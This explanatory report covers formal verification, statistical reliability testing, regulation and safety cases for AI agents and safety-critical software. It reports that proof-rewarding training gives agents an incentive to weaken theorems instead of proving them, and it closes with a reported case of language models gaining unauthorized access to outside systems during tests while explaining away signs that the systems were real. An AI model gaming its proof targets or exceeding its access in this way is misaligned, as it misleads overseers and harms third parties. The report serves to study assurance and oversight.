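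*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that the agents found no new vulnerabilities. That could mean the code is sound or that the specification is too weak to reveal a problem. To tell the difference, the researchers put two old bugs back into test programs, and the agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This shows that the specification is strong enough to reveal at least those two mistakes.

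The 26,000 trusted lines are three times as long as the code of seL4, and a mistake in them could make the theorems meaningless. Mistakes outside the verified part are also a danger. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with machine-checked proofs. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps changing a chat's keys in a way meant to resist quantum computers.

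### Proofs about the software that runs agents

The same methods apply to the programs that carry out language-model agents' decisions. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the software verification company Runtime Verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes. These fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are failures that depend on the order of events.

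Suppose someone went further and proved that no tool in such a library runs before the developer's permission check allows it. Like Moon and Varshney's theorem about monitors, this result would hold for every agent that uses the library, whatever its language model returns. If the formal model included several agents running at once, the result would also hold for teams.

Like a monitor, the theorem would not cover the agents' judgement. It also would not cover errors in the developer's permission check or a tool that does more than its description suggests.

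Cherny's exercise doesn't establish even this much, because Claude wrote the formal model by reading the code. If Claude left out what happens after an error, the proofs wouldn't cover it. The bugs are still real, since a developer can confirm each one in the actual program. But finding no more bugs in the formal model is only weak evidence that the software has no more.

Tolmach and Klaus would prefer a translator that follows fixed rules. Engineers can prove such rules correct, as the developers of CompCert did for a compiler. Correcting one rule also corrects every translation that uses it. The Signal and OSS-Fuzz projects avoid most of the problem by reasoning about compiled instructions. A check that takes less work is to run the program and its formal model on the same random inputs and compare the results. For agents that act at the same time, an abstract formal model may be more useful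 than a literal translation, but somebody has to show that it includes everything the real software can do.

### When the language model writes the specification

Language models are much better at writing valid formal statements than at writing the right ones. The earlier results on agents' requirements showed this for planning tasks, and Tolmach and Klaus collect newer evidence of it in software and mathematics.

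In one benchmark, SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a program that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A formal model of a similar program, ZooKeeper, kept old votes on record, whereas the real program overwrites them. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the code.

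A mathematical example from a 2026 benchmark called FaithformBench shows how a false statement can become provable. The researchers gave a language model this incorrect step:

3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The language model translated the step into Lean but added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof checker would correctly accept a proof of the translated statement. The same thing can happen to a security specification if its assumptions contradict each other, and the proof would then apply to no real system.

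Other studies found similar gaps. One agent wrote Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics; 89.5 per cent passed Lean's automatic checks, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and other language models reviewing these specifications missed a quarter of the failures. Training that rewards finished proofs also gives agents an incentive to make such mistakes, because weakening a theorem can be easier than proving it.

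Developers therefore tend to let agents write the proofs while people remain responsible for the specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this division for the cryptographic library in Windows. People review the formal versions of published standards and the main properties, while agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties. People don't need to review the intermediate properties, because a false or useless one can't lead to a valid proof of the main property.

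This works well in cryptography, where experts have spent years agreeing on standards that a reviewer can compare with the formal version. No comparable standard defines a fraudulent invoice or harmful advice.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. Like Jilk, he points to the gap between symbols and their physical consequences. The threats people fear most involve biology and human behaviour, which he considers too complex to describe with the necessary precision. Even with perfect knowledge of the laws governing them, a prediction would need starting data, which can be as hard to obtain as the laws. He doubts that advances in AI will solve these problems in time.

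Engineers could prove that a machine that manufactures DNA will make only sequences on an approved list, because that depends on its software and a few moving parts. To prove that it never makes anything harmful to people, they would need a formal model of the human body and of what people might do with the product.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for errors that somebody thought to include, but not for an effect that nobody knows about, because ε is then wrong as well.

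Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI system could also succeed by correcting its mistakes, just as a driver gets to work by reacting to traffic without predicting every car. And a world model good enough for one dangerous plan to succeed may not be good enough for a safety guarantee, which has to cover every plan the system might try.

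Their best reply is that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Testing and human supervision also depend on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can examine them. That is a good reason to write world models, but it does not show that they will be accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree with Dickson about starting conditions. They note that nobody could deduce whether a molecule is toxic from physics alone, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

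Defenders of verification add that engineers can often avoid the hardest questions by designing systems that are easy to verify, such as the DNA machine with an approved list. They can also prove properties of each part separately and combine the results. Chip designers already do some of this, but they still test larger designs with random inputs.

The software proofs of 2026 weaken some objections to guaranteed safe AI but not others:

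| Objection | Effect of cheap proofs |
|---|---|
| Proofs take experts years to write | much weaker for software, since agents now write them in weeks |
| Real programs are too large to verify | weaker, although the largest projects assume one thread or cover small test programs |
| AI will not help in time | wrong for software proofs, still open for world models |
| The world model may be inaccurate | none, because a proof checker accepts valid reasoning from false assumptions |
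| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | none |
| The specification may not capture what people want | none, and careless specifications may become more common because proofs cost so little |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also help to write world models, as readable programs that experts could then audit. But a proof checker cannot establish whether a world model is accurate. Researchers have to compare its predictions with what happens, which gives only statistical evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a world model is wrong in at most one step in a million, they would need about three million independent steps without an error. At one step a second, that takes about 35 days, and the result applies only to the conditions they observed.

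## What safety-critical fields require

Three million error-free steps support a claim of at most one error per million steps. Aviation authorities set limits a thousand times lower for the worst failures, and manufacturers cannot show by testing alone that an aircraft meets them. Engineers in such fields have therefore had to work out when a probability is enough and when they need another kind of evidence.

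Safety-critical fields treat physical failures and design errors differently. Physical parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. A design error is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. If a valve sticks on average once in 100,000 hours, and two such valves fail independently, the chance that both stick in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. But two copies of a faulty program fail together when given the same input, so the second copy gives no protection against the error. Regulators accept calculated probabilities for physical failures and ask for other evidence that a design is correct.

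### Failure rates for hardware, objectives for software

The best-known target is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent, and many systems on each aircraft could cause one. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the limit excludes software faults.

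For software, authorities in Europe and the US use DO-178C, a document from 2011 that sets objectives for developers. The number of objectives depends on how bad a failure could be:

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
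| major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

One objective is that developers can trace every piece of code to a requirement. Another, for level A, is that tests show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. None of the objectives specifies a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that methods that predict reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object that the authorities demand a very low failure probability, admit that nobody can demonstrate it, and then certify the software by a method that is not sufficient.

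A supplement called DO-333 allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must show that the proof method is sound and justify each assumption. Proofs can also replace measurements of how much code the tests exercised, if the developers show in other ways that the requirements are complete and the program contains no unintended code. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code does not cover the hardware. Aviation already uses deterministic guarantees about software within a probabilistic assessment of the whole aircraft.

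IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar division. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function used only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 4 allows between one failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures. For software, the standard recommends techniques such as formal methods, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. But Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that specialists still did not agree on what following the practices for a given level shows about a system's reliability.

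### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this equal to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

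Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on p, the probability of failure per trial, with 95 per cent confidence. If p were above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 per cent.

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. If one failure occurred during testing, the upper bound on the failure rate after n hours would rise from 3/n to 4.7/n, and they would need 4.7 billion hours in total.

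Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a test says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million.

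Testing works much better for modest targets. A company that wants its approving agent to accept fewer than 1 in 1,000 forged invoices needs it to reject 3,000 test forgeries without a mistake. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

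Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the formula n ≥ (z/d)² · p̂ for the number of trials n, where p̂ is the observed failure rate, d is the permitted error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 3.8 million randomly chosen cases.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the company showed the agent 30 forgeries 100 times each, and the agent nearly always reached the same verdict on the same forgery, the 3,000 trials would provide little more evidence than 30 trials. The bound would then be about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests that may be related in this way.

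### Fixing faults and adding versions

Developers fix the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing continues. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines whether this makes the testing time manageable. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as its developers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program had a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

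Progress slows because tests tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once every 5,000 years of running time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

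The same paper distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how reliable the system will be in use. Attempts to make a language model misbehave are debug testing. If testers get an agent to leak data in 5 of 100 attempts, the leak rate in use may be much higher or lower, because testers choose unusual requests on purpose.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are related, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

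In practice, the failures of separately written versions of a program are related. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

Tests can reveal that versions tend to fail together, but they cannot show that very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate one joint failure in about 3 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic. Agents that check each other's work pose the same problem, especially if they share a language model.

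### Simulation and earlier evidence

Computers are now fast enough to simulate billions of flight hours. If 1,000 machines each simulated flight at 1,000 times its real speed, 3 billion hours would take about four months. But as Littlewood and Strigini explain, the main doubt is then whether the test equipment is right, including the program that decides whether each result is correct, called the oracle. If the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that occurs once in a million flight hours and always makes the software fail, the simulation may support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour when the real rate is 10⁻⁶.

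Butler and Finelli found one situation in which fast testing would work. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the test for the ten-hour target takes 1.3 years. This does not help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. A purchasing agent may make only a few decisions a day, but the language model that runs it is slow and expensive. At 10 cents a decision, 3,000 trials cost $300 and 3 billion cost $300 million. A person or a program also has to judge every result.

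However, engineers usually have some opinion of a system before they test it, perhaps from proofs about part of it or experience with similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to include such evidence. The engineer states only how confident she is, before any road tests, that a self-driving car meets a certain safety goal. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

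For a test without failures, their result simplifies to

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where n is the number of miles required, p is the failure rate the engineer wants to rule out, ε is the stricter goal, and θ is her initial confidence that the car meets it. The number 19 comes from the 95 per cent confidence required at the end (0.95/0.05).

Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. An engineer who is initially 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is initially 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

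Earlier evidence can therefore help, but not enough for aviation's target. With p = 10⁻⁹ per hour, a goal 100 times stricter than that, and an initial confidence of 90 per cent, the formula gives about 760 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years. If her initial confidence is 95 per cent, she needs no tests, because she already has the confidence they were meant to provide.

That confidence could come from the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has always worked. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method and it succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95 per cent after 18 successes. But an earlier system counts as a success only if it is known to meet the target, and establishing that would take billions of hours for each system.

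A proof is a more promising source. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as evidence that the software may be perfect with respect to its specification, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. To turn that evidence into a probability, engineers would need to know how often "proved" properties later turn out to be false, and in 2011 nobody was collecting such records. Kobeissi has since reported 13 vulnerabilities in libraries with machine-checked proofs, which is a start but does not give a rate.

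Confidence also declines when the system changes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company updates a car's software after the car has completed its 69 million miles. The company needs another 19 million fatality-free miles if it is 99 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe, and about 170 million if it is only 80 per cent sure. Companies update language models every few months, so a long test may be out of date before it ends.

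### Combining a tested system with a proven one

Designers can avoid having to show that complex software almost never fails by arranging the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power stations did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. To achieve a lower failure rate, designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

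Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a way to calculate the benefit when one mechanism is complex and the other is simple enough that it may be perfect. If the complex one fails on a demand with probability p, and the simple one is imperfect with probability q, both fail together with probability at most

p × q

This formula avoids the problem with the three voting programs, which could fail together on hard inputs. Their probabilities described failures on particular inputs, whereas q is the probability that the simple mechanism has any fault at all, which does not depend on the input.

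For example, suppose tests show that a purchasing agent proposes an unapproved payment on at most 1 order in 1,000. A monitor blocks such payments, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the monitor is perfect. The probability that an unapproved payment goes out is then at most 1 in 100,000 per order. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 orders without a failure. The calculation covers only failures that the monitor's rule forbids. It also treats the agent's failure rate and the probability that the monitor is imperfect as known, but an assessor who is too optimistic about the agent may also be too optimistic about the monitor.

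### What regulators ask of learning systems

DO-178C assumes that developers can trace code to requirements, but nobody can trace the weights of a neural network this way. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave. The agency asks for evidence about the training data, robustness, the role of human operators and monitoring after deployment. It also divides AI into four levels, from gathering information (level 0) to automation with little or no human intervention (level 3).

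EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that writes proofs for a proof checker could meet this condition, although the checker would need approval and somebody would still have to review the specification.

These rules are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it hopes to extend to more areas of aviation. In June 2026, it published further draft guidance covering level 3 automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. In the US, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that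 stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control an electricity network, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 9 requires them to test against probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. The law therefore allows probabilistic evidence but sets no maximum probability of failure.

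Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and more rules apply from 2 December (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026). In June, EU governments gave final approval to amendments that postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Aircraft are covered separately by aviation rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account.

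For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe four complementary standards:

| Standard | Main concern |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electronics and software, rated by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the situation |
| ISO 21448 | harm without any fault, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog |
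| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety arguments for AI components |
| UL 4600 | how to examine the evidence for an autonomous vehicle's safety |

These documents contain little about interactions among AI agents. EASA's paper discusses cooperation between AI and people but does not mention teams of AI agents, and Salako and Muhammad's account of the road standards includes no method for verifying such teams. The AI Act is the most explicit, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The Act does not specify how a provider should show this, and a provider who tests each agent separately would miss leaks like the one between the records agent and the mail agent.

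### Safety cases

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides an overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers patterns for such arguments. It notes that engineers may be able to test some autonomous systems sufficiently as a whole, but that this is harder for vehicles because their surroundings vary so much.

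Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus. A planner based on a neural network proposes each movement. A separate checker rejects dangerous proposals, and a simple fallback system then stops the shuttle. The company claims that the shuttle will cause at most one dangerous collision per million hours:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner proposes a dangerous movement at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours on the route without a dangerous proposal |
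| The checker rejects every movement that passes too close to an object it has detected | a proof about the checker's code |
| The sensors and checker together miss at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous proposals | 3,000 different staged situations without a miss |
| The shuttle stops in time after a rejection | a proof about braking distances, and tests of the brakes |
| The shuttle operates only in the conditions tested | software that limits its speed, route and hours, and keeps it parked in bad weather |

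The first and third claims together give one missed danger per million hours, but only if the staged situations resemble those in which the planner really makes mistakes. If low sun interferes with both the planner's cameras and the checker's, the rate could be close to one per 1,000 hours. The company could test the checker on the planner's real mistakes instead, but at one mistake every 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 would take three million hours. It could also give the checker a different type of sensor, or keep the shuttle parked when the sun is low.

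The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish unnecessary interventions from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes twice without need and misses two dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four. They prove that even a cautious-looking treatment of such data can make a system seem much safer than it is. When a monitor intervenes, engineers also have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop does not show that stopping was necessary.

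The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. Littlewood and Strigini also object that engineers often combine different kinds of evidence informally, so nobody can tell how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, requires the people writing a safety case to list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and to deal with each one.

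A false assumption about the environment can undermine even a careful argument. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its language models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also blames the models, which pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Each run involved only one agent, but a proof about a team of agents would have been just as irrelevant if it assumed isolation. A safety case would need evidence that the test cannot reach the internet, such as a program that tries to contact an outside address before each run and cancels the run if it succeeds.
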